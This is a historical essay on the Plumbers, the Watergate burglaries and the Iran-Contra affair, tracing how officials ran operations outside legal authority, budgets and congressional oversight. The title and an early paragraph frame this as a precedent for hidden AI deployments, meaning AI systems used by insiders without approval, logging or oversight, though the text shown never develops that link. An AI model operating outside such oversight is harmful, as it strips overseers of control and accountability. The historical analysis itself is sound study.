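# Off-the-Books Operations Inside the US Government, from the Plumbers to Iran-Contra, as a Precedent for Hidden AI Deployments

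## The two operations and the rules they went around

Twice in fifteen years, people working in or for the White House ran secret operations outside the agencies that should have handled them. In 1971, the Plumbers, a small White House unit formed to stop leaks, burgled a psychiatrist's office. Two of its members then planned the Watergate break-in of June 1972, and the resulting scandal led Richard Nixon to resign the presidency in August 1974. The Iran-Contra affair ran from 1984 to 1986 under Ronald Reagan. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), a White House body whose job is to advise and coordinate, kept a rebel army in Nicaragua supplied after Congress had cut off its funding. They also sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages, and spent some of the proceeds on the rebels.

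Courts, prosecutors and congressional committees later examined both cases at length, so much of how the operations worked is on record. The history is also relevant to a newer risk, a hidden AI deployment, in which insiders use an AI system for government work without the approval, logging or oversight that the rules require. In the older cases, the rules required an operation to pass through an official chain of legal authority, responsible agency, appropriated money and oversight.

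### The Plumbers and Watergate, 1971–1972

In June 1971 newspapers began printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, had leaked. Nixon responded by setting up a Special Investigations Unit inside the White House. The Nixon Foundation's *Watergate Explained* dates the unit to 24 July 1971, six weeks after the first articles. Time's early summary, *Watergate I*, puts it in June, probably through confusion with the papers' publication. The unit's job was to investigate and stop leaks, hence its nickname, "the Plumbers", and to declassify papers that no longer needed protection.

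John Ehrlichman, Nixon's assistant for domestic affairs, supervised the unit. Egil Krogh, an assistant to Ehrlichman, and David Young, who worked with the National Security Council, ran it from day to day. They brought in G. Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent, and E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer.

The unit soon focused mainly on Ellsberg. The best short account of what followed is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. John D. Ehrlichman* (1977), which upheld Ehrlichman's conviction for conspiracy and perjury. Krogh and Young asked the CIA for a psychological profile of Ellsberg, but Young thought the result superficial. The FBI had already tried to interview Ellsberg's psychoanalyst, Dr Lewis Fielding, who refused because of doctor-patient confidentiality. Hunt suggested a "black bag job", meaning a secret entry, and remarked that the FBI no longer did them. The jury rejected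 Ehrlichman's later denial that he had approved a break-in.

Hunt went to Miami in August and enlisted Bernard Barker, who had worked under him in the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Barker brought in Eugenio Martinez and Felipe de Diego. On 2 September the three met Hunt and Liddy in Los Angeles and learned that they were to get into Fielding's office, photograph one patient's file and put it back. The next day Barker and de Diego, dressed as deliverymen, delivered a case of photographic equipment to the office and unlocked the door so the team could get in that night.

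When the burglars returned with Martinez, both the building and the office were locked. Wearing surgical gloves, they forced their way in, broke the office lock and used a crowbar on the filing cabinets. They had been told what to do if they had to break in, so they scattered pills around the room to make the police suspect a drug addict. They did not find Ellsberg's file. Hunt and Liddy reported the failure to Krogh and Young, and the White House's part in the burglary stayed secret for almost two years.

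Neither man suffered much for it. As the 1972 election approached, Liddy became legal counsel to Nixon's campaign organisation, the Committee to Re-elect the President, and brought its managers a plan code-named Gemstone. According to the Ford Library, the plan included kidnapping, burglary, electronic surveillance and the use of prostitutes to gather intelligence on opponents. John Mitchell, who had resigned as attorney general to run the campaign, balked at the plan's scale and cost but eventually approved a cheaper version. That version still included a burglary of the Democratic National Committee's headquarters in the Watergate complex in Washington.

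Hunt used Barker and Martinez again. Three others joined them: Frank Sturgis; Virgilio Gonzales, a locksmith; and James McCord, a former CIA man who worked on the campaign committee's security. Over the Memorial Day weekend in 1972 they got in, photographed files and bugged telephones. Mitchell was unsatisfied with the results, so they went back in the early hours of 17 June to take more photographs and replace faulty bugs. A security guard, Frank Wills, noticed tape over the bolt of a door that should have been locked and called the police, who arrested all five men inside the office. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force, the independent office that took over the investigation in 1973, later recounted that by January 1973 the five, along with Hunt and Liddy, had been convicted for their parts in the conspiracy, burglary and wiretapping.

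By then, though, Hunt and Liddy were doing campaign work for a private committee, so the Watergate burglary was not strictly a government operation. The special prosecutors assigned the Plumbers and the Watergate break-in to separate task forces. The two burglaries still belong in one story because the same planners used the same methods and some of the same burglars. The cover-up also connects them. The House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974) charged that Nixon's obstruction after the arrests served partly to conceal "other unlawful covert activities".

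### Warrants and the FBI in 1971

To get Ellsberg's medical file lawfully, the Plumbers would have had to go through the FBI and then a judge. The FBI was already on the case, which is why its agents had approached Fielding. Under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, investigators who want to search an uncooperative witness's private office must generally show a judge probable cause and get a warrant for that specific place. A judge might well have refused a request to read a psychiatrist's notes, but the Plumbers never asked one.

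Ehrlichman's lawyers argued that the president's authority over foreign affairs included a power to approve searches without a warrant, and that a president could delegate that power. The trial judge had ruled that no foreign-affairs exception to the warrant requirement could excuse a physical break-in. The D.C. Circuit left that question open and rejected the claim because nobody asserted that the president or the attorney general had authorised this search. Two of the three judges also disagreed with the Justice Department, which had told the court that approval from either official could justify a physical entry without a warrant even when there was no emergency.

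Even the most permissive reading offered required the president or the attorney general to take responsibility for a particular search, and neither did so for the Fielding burglary.

### Arming the contras, 1984–1986

The left-wing Sandinista movement took power in Nicaragua in 1979. By December 1981 the United States was supporting the contras, the rebels fighting the new government, through a CIA programme. Many in Congress feared another Vietnam, and from 1982 Congress attached a series of limits to spending bills, known as the Boland Amendments after Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. A memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* folder, from the files of the White House counsel, sets out the versions in order.

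| In force | What Congress permitted |
|---|---|
| December 1982 to December 1983 | No CIA or Defense Department money for overthrowing the Nicaraguan government or provoking a war between Nicaragua and Honduras |
| December 1983 to October 1984 | Up to $24 million for military support |
| October 1984 to December 1985 | No money for military support, direct or indirect |
| August 1985 to March 1986, alongside the ban | $27 million in humanitarian aid, with the CIA and Defense Department barred from handling it |
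| December 1985 to October 1986 | The ban continued, with exceptions for communications equipment, training in its use, and intelligence advice |
| From October 1986 | $100 million, including military aid |

The first version restricted support for the contras according to its purpose. Boland had offered it as a substitute for a stricter text by Representative Tom Harkin, which would have barred support for the contras' military activities whatever the aim. Senator Christopher Dodd warned that there were "any number of ways of circumventing that prohibition", and administration officials soon found one. In 1983 they told Congress that the rebels might want to overthrow the Sandinistas, but the United States only wanted to stop arms reaching guerrillas in El Salvador. Later versions, from December 1983, closed that gap by covering the effects of support as well as its purpose.

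The news in spring 1984 that the CIA had helped mine Nicaraguan harbours ended the official programme. On 12 October 1984 Reagan signed the full ban, the version people usually mean by the Boland Amendment. It applied to funds "available to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Department of Defense, or any other agency" of the United States "involved in intelligence activities". No such money could go to anything with the purpose or effect of "supporting, directly or indirectly, military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua". Boland told the House that this covered salaries and even transfers of equipment that had cost nothing. CIA headquarters sent its field stations a "cease and desist" order.

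The NSC staff had already begun to fill the gap. According to *Iran/contra*, the narrative part of the independent counsel's final report, national security adviser Robert McFarlane had persuaded Saudi Arabia by May 1984 to pay the contras a monthly sum. McFarlane had Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a Marine on the NSC staff, arrange a covert bank account for the money. That summer North asked Richard Secord, a retired Air Force major general, to help the contra leader Adolfo Calero buy weapons. North also obtained intelligence from the CIA and passed it to contra commanders.

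For the first year this was a loose arrangement. Calero decided how to spend most of the Saudi money, and arms dealers competed for it. North ended that at an all-night meeting in Miami on 28 June 1985, where he announced that the cash payments to Calero would stop and that Secord would buy and deliver all the weapons. Secord hired air crews, acquired aircraft, and arranged warehouses and landing rights across Central America. He and his business partner, Albert Hakim, also held the Swiss bank accounts. They called the whole network the Enterprise.

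By early 1986 the network could use El Salvador's Ilopango air base, and American officials had won Costa Rica's agreement to an airstrip near the Nicaraguan border. The State Department's humanitarian programme for the contras also stored its goods at Ilopango and hired the same air contractor, so the programme and the network's supply operation became very hard to tell apart. In April 1986 the Enterprise flew a planeload of military supplies to contra units in southern Nicaragua, and deliveries sped up that August and September. The Iran-Contra Committees, the House and Senate panels that investigated the affair in 1987, reported that North had planes, pilots, an airfield, a ship and secure communications devices at his disposal. They called the Enterprise "the secret arm of the NSC staff".

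### Missiles for Iran, 1985–1986

The Iran operation began separately. By the summer of 1985, militants in Lebanon held seven Americans hostage, and Iran had influence over their captors. The United States had an arms embargo on Iran and a public policy of making no concessions to terrorists. Israel nevertheless proposed sending American-made missiles from its own stocks to Iran in exchange for the hostages, and Reagan approved. The go-between was Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian businessman whom the CIA had formally advised other agencies to avoid.

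The Office of Independent Counsel counted three Israeli shipments in 1985. The first 96 TOW anti-tank missiles arrived on 20 August, and no hostage came home. Another 408 followed on 14 September, and the kidnappers released the Reverend Benjamin Weir a day later. In November Israel tried to send 80 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles through a European country, whose government refused the flights. North turned to a friend at the CIA, and an airline that the agency secretly owned carried 18 of the missiles to Tehran, but no hostage was freed. The Iranians had expected a weapon that could hit high-flying aircraft, but these missiles could not, and they had Israeli markings.

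In December John Poindexter succeeded McFarlane as national security adviser, and North took over the project. In January 1986 the United States began selling missiles to Iran directly. Ghorbanifar paid into a Swiss account that Secord controlled. Secord paid the CIA the price the Pentagon had set, and the CIA bought the missiles from the Army. A charter company flew them to Israel, and an Israeli-chartered plane took them on to Iran. Secord served as a cut-out, an intermediary who hides the link between two parties.

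A thousand TOW missiles went to Iran this way in February 1986, and again no hostage was released. In May, McFarlane, who had left office by then, flew to Tehran with a pallet of HAWK missile parts. He expected the release of every hostage, but left after three days of fruitless talks. Father Lawrence Jenco was released in late July, and Reagan then approved shipment of the remaining parts. A final 500 TOWs arrived on 28 October, and David Jacobsen was released on 2 November. But kidnappers in Beirut had seized two more Americans in September, and the Iran-Contra Committees concluded that the sales had not reduced the number of hostages.

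Iran paid far more for each missile than the Pentagon charged, and the difference stayed in the Enterprise's accounts. The diversion was North's use of part of this money for the contras. The first of it came from the failed HAWK shipment of November 1985. Israel had advanced the transport costs for 120 missiles, but only 18 were flown, and North told Secord to use the leftover money for the contras.

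Both operations were exposed in less than two months. On 5 October 1986 Sandinista soldiers shot down an Enterprise cargo plane and captured the one survivor, Eugene Hasenfus. Officials denied any government connection, and on 17 October Congress released the $100 million in new contra aid. On 3 November the Lebanese magazine *Al-Shiraa* reported McFarlane's trip to Tehran. On 25 November Attorney General Edwin Meese announced the diversion on national television. Poindexter resigned, and North went back to the Marines.

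### Findings, notice and money

In 1985 a covert operation needed a longer chain of approval than the Plumbers had faced, starting with the president. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, a 1974 statute, required the president to make a finding, a formal determination that the operation was needed. Reagan's own orders required him to give this approval personally and in writing. One of those orders, Executive Order 12333, confined covert operations to the CIA and any other intelligence body the president specifically authorised.

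Section 501, added to the National Security Act in 1980, required the executive to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". For unusually sensitive operations, the president could tell just eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. If the president gave no advance notice, the law still required notice "in a timely fashion" but didn't specify a number of days. Money for the operations had to come from an appropriation, and officials had to account for it.

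The contra operation skipped all of these steps. The president gave no written approval, and nobody notified Congress or accounted for the funds.

Lawyers disagreed over whether the Boland ban covered the NSC staff. According to the memorandum at the Reagan Library, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it did, because Executive Order 12333 made the council the highest executive body for foreign intelligence. The Intelligence Oversight Board, which advised the White House on such questions, told Poindexter the opposite in September 1985. The board reasoned that Congress had not named the NSC, that a companion statute used narrower language, and that the staff's role was to coordinate rather than operate.

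By September 1985 that last point no longer described the staff. North was controlling the money, had chosen the arms supplier and was seeking an air base. The board itself acknowledged that the ban might cover North anyway, because the Defense Department paid his salary. Executive Order 12333 also makes the exemption harder to defend. The spending ban covered the NSC staff if it was an intelligence body, and if it was not, it needed a specific presidential authorisation to run covert operations, which it did not have. The special prosecutor concluded in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* that the support violated the ban.

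Iran is more mixed. All three shipments of 1985 went ahead before Reagan had signed any finding. The CIA's part in the November flight alarmed the agency's lawyers, and on 5 December Reagan signed a finding meant to approve it after the fact. A new finding of 17 January 1986 covered the direct sales. Both findings came with a decision not to tell Congress, which still knew nothing ten months after the second. The dates mattered legally, as a document at the Reagan Library records. Charles Cooper, an assistant attorney general, advised on 12 November 1986 that the arms sales were lawful so long as a finding existed. Five days later he read a draft chronology from the NSC staff and learned that Israel had shipped arms before the January finding.

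Under arms export law, Israel could resell American weapons only to an eligible buyer and with prior notice to Congress. Iran was ineligible because it was a state sponsor of terrorism. American sales to Israel above $14 million also required a report to Congress, and McFarlane had told North to keep each replacement order for Israel below that figure. The direct sales of 1986 avoided these rules by using the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy from another. The Pentagon sold the weapons to the CIA, so on paper the first sale was domestic. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, a lawyer, had told Reagan in 1985 that the shipments made that year were illegal. Reagan's Justice Department later maintained that they were legal, and the Office of Independent Counsel said only that the arms sales "may have violated" the export law.

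### What makes an apparatus parallel

A parallel apparatus is a working organisation that government insiders run outside the agencies, budgets and reporting rules that should govern its kind of work. It needs a group of people with continuing tasks and some way to pay for them, so a single unlawful order does not count, nor does an official who leaks or lies. The Plumbers qualify because they took over an investigation that belonged to the FBI, answered to a domestic policy aide and drew part of their money from campaign contributions. North's contra network fits the definition more fully because it had replaced almost everything the CIA used to provide.

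Secrecy alone doesn't show that an operation was off the books. The CIA's own contra programme, from 1981 to 1984, was secret but authorised. Reagan signed findings for it in December 1981 and September 1983, and Congress appropriated the money. The agency was not always frank, and the Iran-Contra Committees faulted its notice to Congress about the harbour mining. Even so, legislators knew enough about the programme to fight over it, cap its funding and finally shut it down.

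An agency can break the law through its own hierarchy, so illegality alone doesn't make an operation off-the-books either. The articles of impeachment that the House Judiciary Committee approved in 1974 cover the two kinds of abuse in separate paragraphs. One accuses Nixon of misusing the FBI, the Secret Service and other executive personnel for surveillance that served no lawful purpose, and of having some of the FBI's records of it concealed. The next deals with the Plumbers, "a secret investigative unit within the office of the President". In the FBI's case, the agents, budget and records all belonged to an established bureau with superiors and filing rooms, so a later investigator would at least know where to look.

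The direct missile sales of 1986 are hard to classify as either authorised or off the books. Like an authorised programme, they had a signed finding, the attorney general's approval, Army missiles and CIA staff. But nobody told Congress, a private company handled the sale, and the profits went into Swiss accounts for which nobody in the government kept the books. North testified that he did not know how Secord and Hakim had actually spent the money.

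## How the operations were authorised

Nixon and Reagan each went outside the official chain after someone inside it refused them. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover stopped a White House plan for burglary and mail-opening in 1970, and Congress cut off military aid to the contras in 1984. Neither president signed an order for the Fielding burglary or for North's supply network. They told their aides forcefully what result they wanted, and the aides worked out the details among themselves. The arms sales to Iran are a partial exception, because Reagan approved them himself and eventually signed the approval.

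### The Huston Plan, 1970

Before Nixon had the Plumbers, he turned to the intelligence agencies. He suspected that foreign powers were behind the protests against the Vietnam War, and when the agencies found little sign of it, his aides blamed poor intelligence collection. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, had cut back the bureau's break-ins and bugging in the mid-1960s. On 5 June 1970 Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency for a joint report on the problem. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide in his twenties, steered the drafting.

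The report ran to 43 pages and listed options for the president to approve or reject. All four directors signed it on 25 June, but Hoover had added footnotes objecting to most of the proposed changes. Prados and Nichter point out in *Spying on Americans* (2020) that by approving those changes, the president would have authorised intrusive methods over the objections of his own FBI.

Huston recommended the strongest options anyway, in a memo to H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff. The Church Committee, a Senate panel that later investigated the intelligence agencies, published the details in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Huston wrote that secretly opening mail was illegal and that break-ins were "clearly illegal" and amounted to burglary, but he also called break-ins the most fruitful tool available. He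 later explained that he chose the word "burglary" to give the president the worst possible interpretation of what he was approving.

Nixon approved the plan on 14 July without marking the report. Haldeman relayed the decision to Huston in a memo, adding that the president was too busy to see Hoover about it and simply wanted the plan put into motion. So on 23 July Huston sent the directive to the four agencies over his own signature. General Donald Bennett, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, joked to an assistant that the White House had passed the directive down about as low as it could go.

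Hoover went straight to John Mitchell, then the attorney general, who had never heard of the plan. In a follow-up memo he offered to carry it out at Mitchell's direction, but said the FBI would keep asking for Mitchell's authorisation in individual cases. He seems to have worried more about exposure than about civil liberties. William Sullivan, a senior FBI official who had worked with Huston, recalled Hoover saying that he had approved such operations for years, that the danger of getting caught was growing, and that he had no objection "providing someone higher than myself approves of it".

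Mitchell saw Nixon on 27 July, and Nixon withdrew the plan. By Nixon's account, Mitchell warned him that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefit. Huston remembered a blunter warning, that Hoover could leak the plan and leave the president in an untenable position. Within a day, the agencies unstapled their copies of the directive, photocopied them and sent them back.

The agencies were already running programmes of doubtful legality. The CIA was opening Americans' mail, and the NSA was picking out the international messages of Americans on a watch list. The report mentioned neither programme, so the directors were asking Nixon to permit mail-opening without telling him that it was already happening. Both programmes continued after he withdrew the plan. The official chain had denied him burglaries and wiretaps run on White House instructions, which no senior official was willing to sign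 for.

### Nixon's taped orders, summer 1971

Nixon remembered Huston's plan a year later. On 17 June 1971, days after the first Pentagon Papers article, Haldeman told him that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, might hold a file on Lyndon Johnson's 1968 decision to stop bombing North Vietnam. Haldeman thought they could use it to blackmail Johnson. According to the tape transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Richard Nixon, John D. Ehrlichman, H. R. “Bob” Haldeman, Henry A. Kissinger*, Nixon told Haldeman to implement the plan "on a thievery basis" and to blow the safe.

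Nixon repeated the order on 30 June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Said to Reveal Nixon Break-In Order*, and the next morning he asked Haldeman, his chief of staff, whether the burglary had happened. It had not, and there is no evidence that it ever did, although Nixon had told Haldeman three times in two weeks to arrange it.

Nixon then demanded someone willing to do the work. In a talk with Haldeman on 1 July, excerpted in *I Want the Brookings Institute Safe Cleaned Out* (2023) from the University of Virginia's Miller Center, he complained about lawyers, said he could not use a "high-minded lawyer like John Ehrlichman", and wanted a man by half past twelve. In another excerpt from that day, the Miller Center's *I Really Need a Son of a Bitch* (2023), he said he was avoiding the official agencies because the FBI would not get into this sort of thing and Mitchell found it abhorrent.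 He wanted to track down every leak and plant damaging stories about his opponents in the press, and he promised to direct the new man himself.

By lunchtime, the plan for one man had become a plan for a team. In the Miller Center's *You Need a Team* (2023), Haldeman counts it as an advantage that a former CIA man they were considering already worked outside the government, because they could hire him as a consultant. Neither speaker mentions what legal authority such a team would have.

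Ehrlichman ended up supervising the Plumbers. The Nixon Library's *Transcript of a conversation between the President, John Ehrlichman, and Egil Krogh* records that Nixon met the two men on 24 July about leaks from the arms talks with the Soviet Union. Time's *More Evidence* reported that Nixon told Krogh and Young to do whatever was necessary to get information on Ellsberg. An aide could take that as permission for almost anything, and Nixon could later say that he had ordered nothing specific.

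### The Krogh and Young memo

Ehrlichman gave the specific order for the Fielding burglary. In August 1971 Krogh and Young sent him a memo recommending a "covert operation" to examine the medical files held by Ellsberg's psychoanalyst. Ehrlichman approved it on the condition that it not be "traceable back to the White House".

At his trial, Ehrlichman said he had thought he was approving a conventional private investigation. Time reported that he had earlier told senators the files were needed for the psychological profile and not to smear Ellsberg. The memo gave his account some support, since it never mentioned a break-in, and a White House might want to keep even a lawful inquiry into a man's psychiatric history quiet. But the D.C. Circuit noted that everyone in the unit understood what "covert operation" meant, and the jury found that Ehrlichman had authorised the search. Krogh and Young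 turned Ehrlichman's condition into a working rule that nobody employed by the White House was to enter the office, which is why Hunt went to Miami to recruit.

The burglary may also have been planned earlier than the memo suggests. Hunt sent Charles Colson, another Nixon aide, a list of proposed actions against Ellsberg on 28 July, before the CIA had produced its disappointing profile. Grace Simmons, who found the list in an archive, argues in *Memorandum from Howard Hunt to Charles Colson, July 28, 1971* that the unit intended from the start both to get a profile and to break in. If so, the weak profile was more an excuse for the burglary than its cause, and Ehrlichman approved a plan his staff had already settled on.

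On 8 September Krogh showed Ehrlichman photographs of Fielding's wrecked office, and Ehrlichman refused Hunt and Liddy's proposal to try Fielding's apartment next. *The Room Where It Happened*, by Dail, tells this story, but it is a friendly account because Dail is the literary agent for Krogh's book. The refusal held, so the unit's chain of command worked, but it ended at Ehrlichman, a domestic policy aide who had no power to authorise a search of anyone's office.

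Ehrlichman's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that the president's use of that power could cover him too. Krogh had already abandoned the argument. Time's *The Fuse Burns Ever Closer* reports that when he pleaded guilty, he told the court he could no longer in conscience use national security as a defence.

### How Liddy's plan got through

No official can authorise a burglary for an election committee, so Liddy's campaign plan could have no legal authority. Approval meant only that Mitchell, as campaign manager, would let Liddy spend the money. In February 1972 Mitchell, the White House counsel John Dean and the campaign's deputy director Jeb Magruder were still stalling. According to The New York Review of Books, Colson then went outside the usual channels to press for action.

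Mitchell eventually accepted a cheaper version of the 1972 plan, although he had helped to kill the Huston Plan in 1970 and later testified that he had been very much opposed to its break-ins. He had been reacting then to a complete list of illegal methods, which the FBI director had given him with objections attached. In 1972 the people around him were haggling over scale and cost, and each cut made the plan look more reasonable.

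### Reagan's instruction on the contras

Reagan told McFarlane, and later Poindexter, to keep the contras together "body and soul", a phrase from McFarlane's testimony. The phrase is central to *President Reagan*, the chapter in which Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh, the prosecutor appointed in December 1986, examined the president's own conduct. Reagan said he had also told them to stay within the law, including the Boland Amendment. Walsh thought these instructions left the staff with two virtually incompatible objectives.

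On 25 June 1984, before the full ban existed, Reagan and his senior advisers discussed asking other countries to pay for the contras. Secretary of State George Shultz and William Casey, the director of the CIA, argued over whether the White House chief of staff, James Baker, had called this an impeachable offence. Nobody who knew of the Saudi commitment mentioned it. Reagan ended the meeting by saying that if the story got out, "we'll all be hanging by our thumbs in front of the White House". McFarlane took that as an order to withhold the information from Congress, though not to lie if asked.

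The next day Attorney General William French Smith told Casey that he saw no legal problem, provided that the other countries spent their own money and got no promise of repayment. Smith gave this advice before the full ban. It covered gifts from foreign governments, but not an NSC staff officer buying aircraft and directing arms deliveries.

How much Reagan knew about that side of the operation is still in dispute. In April 1985 he telephoned the president of Honduras to get a seized shipment of contra weapons released. An October 1985 request for reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua is marked "President Approved". North wrote in an attached note that the contras would get the resulting intelligence and two recoilless rifles for sinking an arms ship, and that the president should be told. Poindexter couldn't remember whether he had told Reagan, but he did tell a grand jury that Reagan knew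 Secord was running the private supply effort.

Reagan swore that he had never approved moving the CIA's contra work to the NSC staff, and testified that he had no "inkling" the staff was guiding the contras' military strategy. But in May 1987 he told editors that he had been closely involved in decisions about supporting the contras, and said, "It was my idea to begin with." He may have meant support in general, including legal support. The Independent Counsel found no evidence that would prove to a jury that he knew of the illegal support.

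### Casey's idea and the Oversight Board's opinion

North also named Casey as a sponsor. He testified that as early as 1984 Casey wanted an overseas entity to carry out operations for American foreign policy that was "self-financing, independent of appropriated monies". The Village Voice's *What the Iran-Contra Report Leaves Out* (1987), a fierce attack from the left, treats creating this entity as the purpose of the whole affair. Casey had died before North testified and could not respond, and North had an obvious interest in showing that a senior official had backed him.

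Some evidence still supports his story. The Office of Independent Counsel concluded that Casey was instrumental in pairing North with Secord, and the Enterprise's accounts held reserves for future projects. If the story is true, the contra operation was more than a stopgap until Congress restored military aid in October 1986. A permanent body with its own income would have let officials run covert operations without ever having to ask Congress for money again.

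The NSC staff's best legal document was the Intelligence Oversight Board's opinion that the Boland Amendment did not bind them. The board's lawyer gave it in September 1985, eleven months into the ban and more than two months after North had taken over arms purchasing in Miami. North could point to the opinion later, but he can't have relied on it when he started. It also did not provide the specific presidential authorisation that Reagan's executive order required.

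Administration lawyers never agreed on whether the NSC was an intelligence agency. In December 1986 Charles Cooper, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, found it "clear" that it was one under the National Security Act, which helped him defend the 1985 missile shipments. Meese, his boss, testified the following year that it was certainly not one, which supported the argument that the Boland Amendment did not cover the NSC. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a term can mean different things in different statutes. But each lawyer gave his opinion after the operation it helped defend had begun.

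### The findings of December 1985 and January 1986

The Iran sales can be traced to the president much more clearly. Reagan approved the Israeli shipments of 1985 in advance, though only orally. Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, advised that the president could authorise the agency's part in the November flight by signing a finding afterwards. Reagan later said he did not recall signing the finding on 5 December. Poindexter kept it in his safe and destroyed it when the affair became public.

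A finding is supposed to make the president take responsibility while there is still time to refuse. One signed afterwards can't do that, though it can protect the people who have already acted. A year later, Cooper argued that Reagan had approved the flight orally in advance and that an oral finding satisfied the statute. But Reagan's own directive on covert action required such decisions to be in writing, and the Independent Counsel found no evidence that Reagan had known beforehand that the CIA would take part.

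Weinberger and Shultz both opposed the sales at a meeting with Reagan on 7 December, two days after he signed, and Weinberger raised the export law. Reagan replied that he could explain breaking a statute to the American people, but could not explain letting the hostages die for fear of breaking one. By 1992 he had forgotten the conversation, but he told Walsh's investigators that the remark sounded like something he would have said and that he still believed it. The records of the contra operation and the Plumbers do not show a president going ahead with a specific operation after facing the legal objection to it so directly.

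The finding of 17 January 1986 was more careful legal work. It drew on a 1981 opinion by Smith, which held that the president could transfer arms outside the usual export laws to achieve a significant intelligence objective. Smith had added that the congressional intelligence committees must be told, but Meese dropped that requirement.

Meese based his argument on section 501's rule that Congress must get timely notice of any operation it had not heard about in advance. He reasoned that this rule would be unnecessary unless the president could sometimes give no prior notice to anyone, not even the eight congressional leaders. The administration then said that notice would not be timely until the hostages were safe, so the delay had no fixed end.

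Read more plainly, the rule on timely notice covers cases where only the eight leaders were told at first. The Independent Counsel leaned towards that view but accepted that Meese's reading was not frivolous, and that a president who followed his attorney general's advice could hardly be prosecuted for doing so.

The January finding gave three purposes: a more moderate government in Iran, better intelligence, and the release of the hostages. It did not mention the contras or making a profit, so it did not authorise the diversion. Poindexter told Congress that he had approved the diversion on his own without telling Reagan, though he believed Reagan would have agreed. North testified that he thought the president had authorised it. Meese and Donald Regan, who had succeeded Baker as chief of staff, described Reagan as shocked when he heard about the diversion on 24 November 1986.

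Walsh could not prove that Reagan knew the arms sales were paying for the contras, but he found it hard to believe that Reagan would otherwise have put up with Iran repeatedly letting him down in 1986. This inference isn't strong, because by the account of the December meeting, Reagan cared enough about the hostages to break the law for them, and that is enough to explain why he kept trying.

### Whose operation was Iran-Contra?

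The case that the staff had gone rogue rests mainly on Poindexter's testimony and on how little Reagan seems to have been told. When Hasenfus was captured, Poindexter assured Reagan that the government had nothing to do with the flight, and Reagan repeated this to reporters the next day. The conspiracy charge against North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim also supports this case, because it implies that the staff was working against the president. As the Independent Counsel's *The Operational Conspiracy* describes the charge, the four overcharged Iran to build up a fund they controlled, and so endangered the hostage releases that Reagan wanted.

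The rogue-staff story fits the rest of the affair badly. On 12 November 1986, before the diversion came out, Reagan told congressional leaders that the Iran initiative was "not a rogue op", according to notes taken by the National Security Council's lawyer. The Office of Independent Counsel concluded that the policies behind both operations had been reviewed and developed at the highest levels of the administration. Of the senior officials who knew about the Iran sales, only Weinberger and Shultz objected, and nobody on the NSC objected to keeping the contras going despite the limits Congress had set. Walsh also concluded that Reagan's most senior advisers had joined in a strategy of making McFarlane, Poindexter and North the scapegoats, which would make the rogue-staff story partly the administration's own defence.

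The Tower Commission, which Reagan appointed after the diversion came out, criticised him as a hands-off president who had left his advisers unsupervised. The majority of the Iran-Contra Committees went further and held him ultimately responsible, arguing that if he did not know what his national security advisers were doing, he should have. Walsh had several more years to investigate, as well as notes by Regan, Weinberger and Shultz's aide that had been withheld from the earlier inquiries. Even so, he found little evidence that council members knew about most of the actual contra supply work.

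The committees' Republican minority report rejected the premise. It accepted that the White House had made mistakes, but described the affair as part of a long struggle over foreign policy in which Congress had overreached. It argued that the Constitution gives the president the leading role in dealing with other countries, and that Congress cannot take that role away by attaching conditions to spending bills.

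The Reagan administration had a better case for its Iran-Contra operations than its critics allowed. Congress had six different sets of rules on the contras in under four years, and ended up funding the weapons it had earlier refused to fund. Independent counsel Lawrence Walsh, a critic of the administration, conceded that talking to foreign heads of state is an essential presidential function, that even statutory limits on it "may be questionable", and that impeachment was the proper remedy for a president who went too far. He thought Reagan's view of his own powers over the Iran sales was not frivolous.

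Secrecy is the main difficulty for the minority's argument. Reagan had signed the Boland Amendment, and he said he had told his staff to obey it. If he thought it unconstitutional, he could have vetoed it or openly defied it, and Congress and the courts could have responded. His aides instead told Congress that they were complying. The conspiracy charge against the four men also depended on deceit. Since 1924 the Supreme Court has defined conspiracy to defraud the United States as including any agreement to obstruct a lawful government function by deceit, and Judge Gerhard Gesell, who presided over North's case, ruled that the charge described a crime. The Independent Counsel acknowledged that the same agreement would not have been that crime without the deceit.

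Each of the three readings fits a different part of the affair. The constitutional argument is strongest for the Iran sales, because they were Reagan's policy and he made the decision himself. The contra supply operation served his goal, but his staff chose the methods, and he may not have known them in detail. On the surviving evidence, the diversion was the decision of Poindexter and North.

The minority's theory was weakest where the administration most needed it, on the diversion and North's military work. A president's constitutional powers can excuse only operations that the president has decided on, and Reagan's defence was that he had decided on neither. Ehrlichman had faced the same problem ten years earlier, when he claimed a presidential power that nobody would say the president had used.

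## Who was recruited and why they agreed

The Plumbers had a staff of five and brought in three more men for the Fielding burglary. The contra supply network had 25 people on salary by mid-1986. In both cases, a few senior officials wanted a result and left the arrangements to a small group of managers. The managers hired veterans of the CIA, the FBI or the Air Force, who then found people for the riskiest jobs.

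| Layer | Plumbers, 1971 | Contra and Iran operations, 1984–1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior sponsors | Three: Nixon, Ehrlichman and Colson | Four: Reagan, Casey, McFarlane and Poindexter |
| Managers | Two: Krogh and Young | Three: North, Secord and Hakim |
| Experienced operators | Two: Hunt and Liddy | Four: Thomas Clines, Rafael Quintero, Richard Gadd and Robert Dutton |
| Hired hands | Three burglars, plus the unit's secretary | Most of the 25 people on the payroll |

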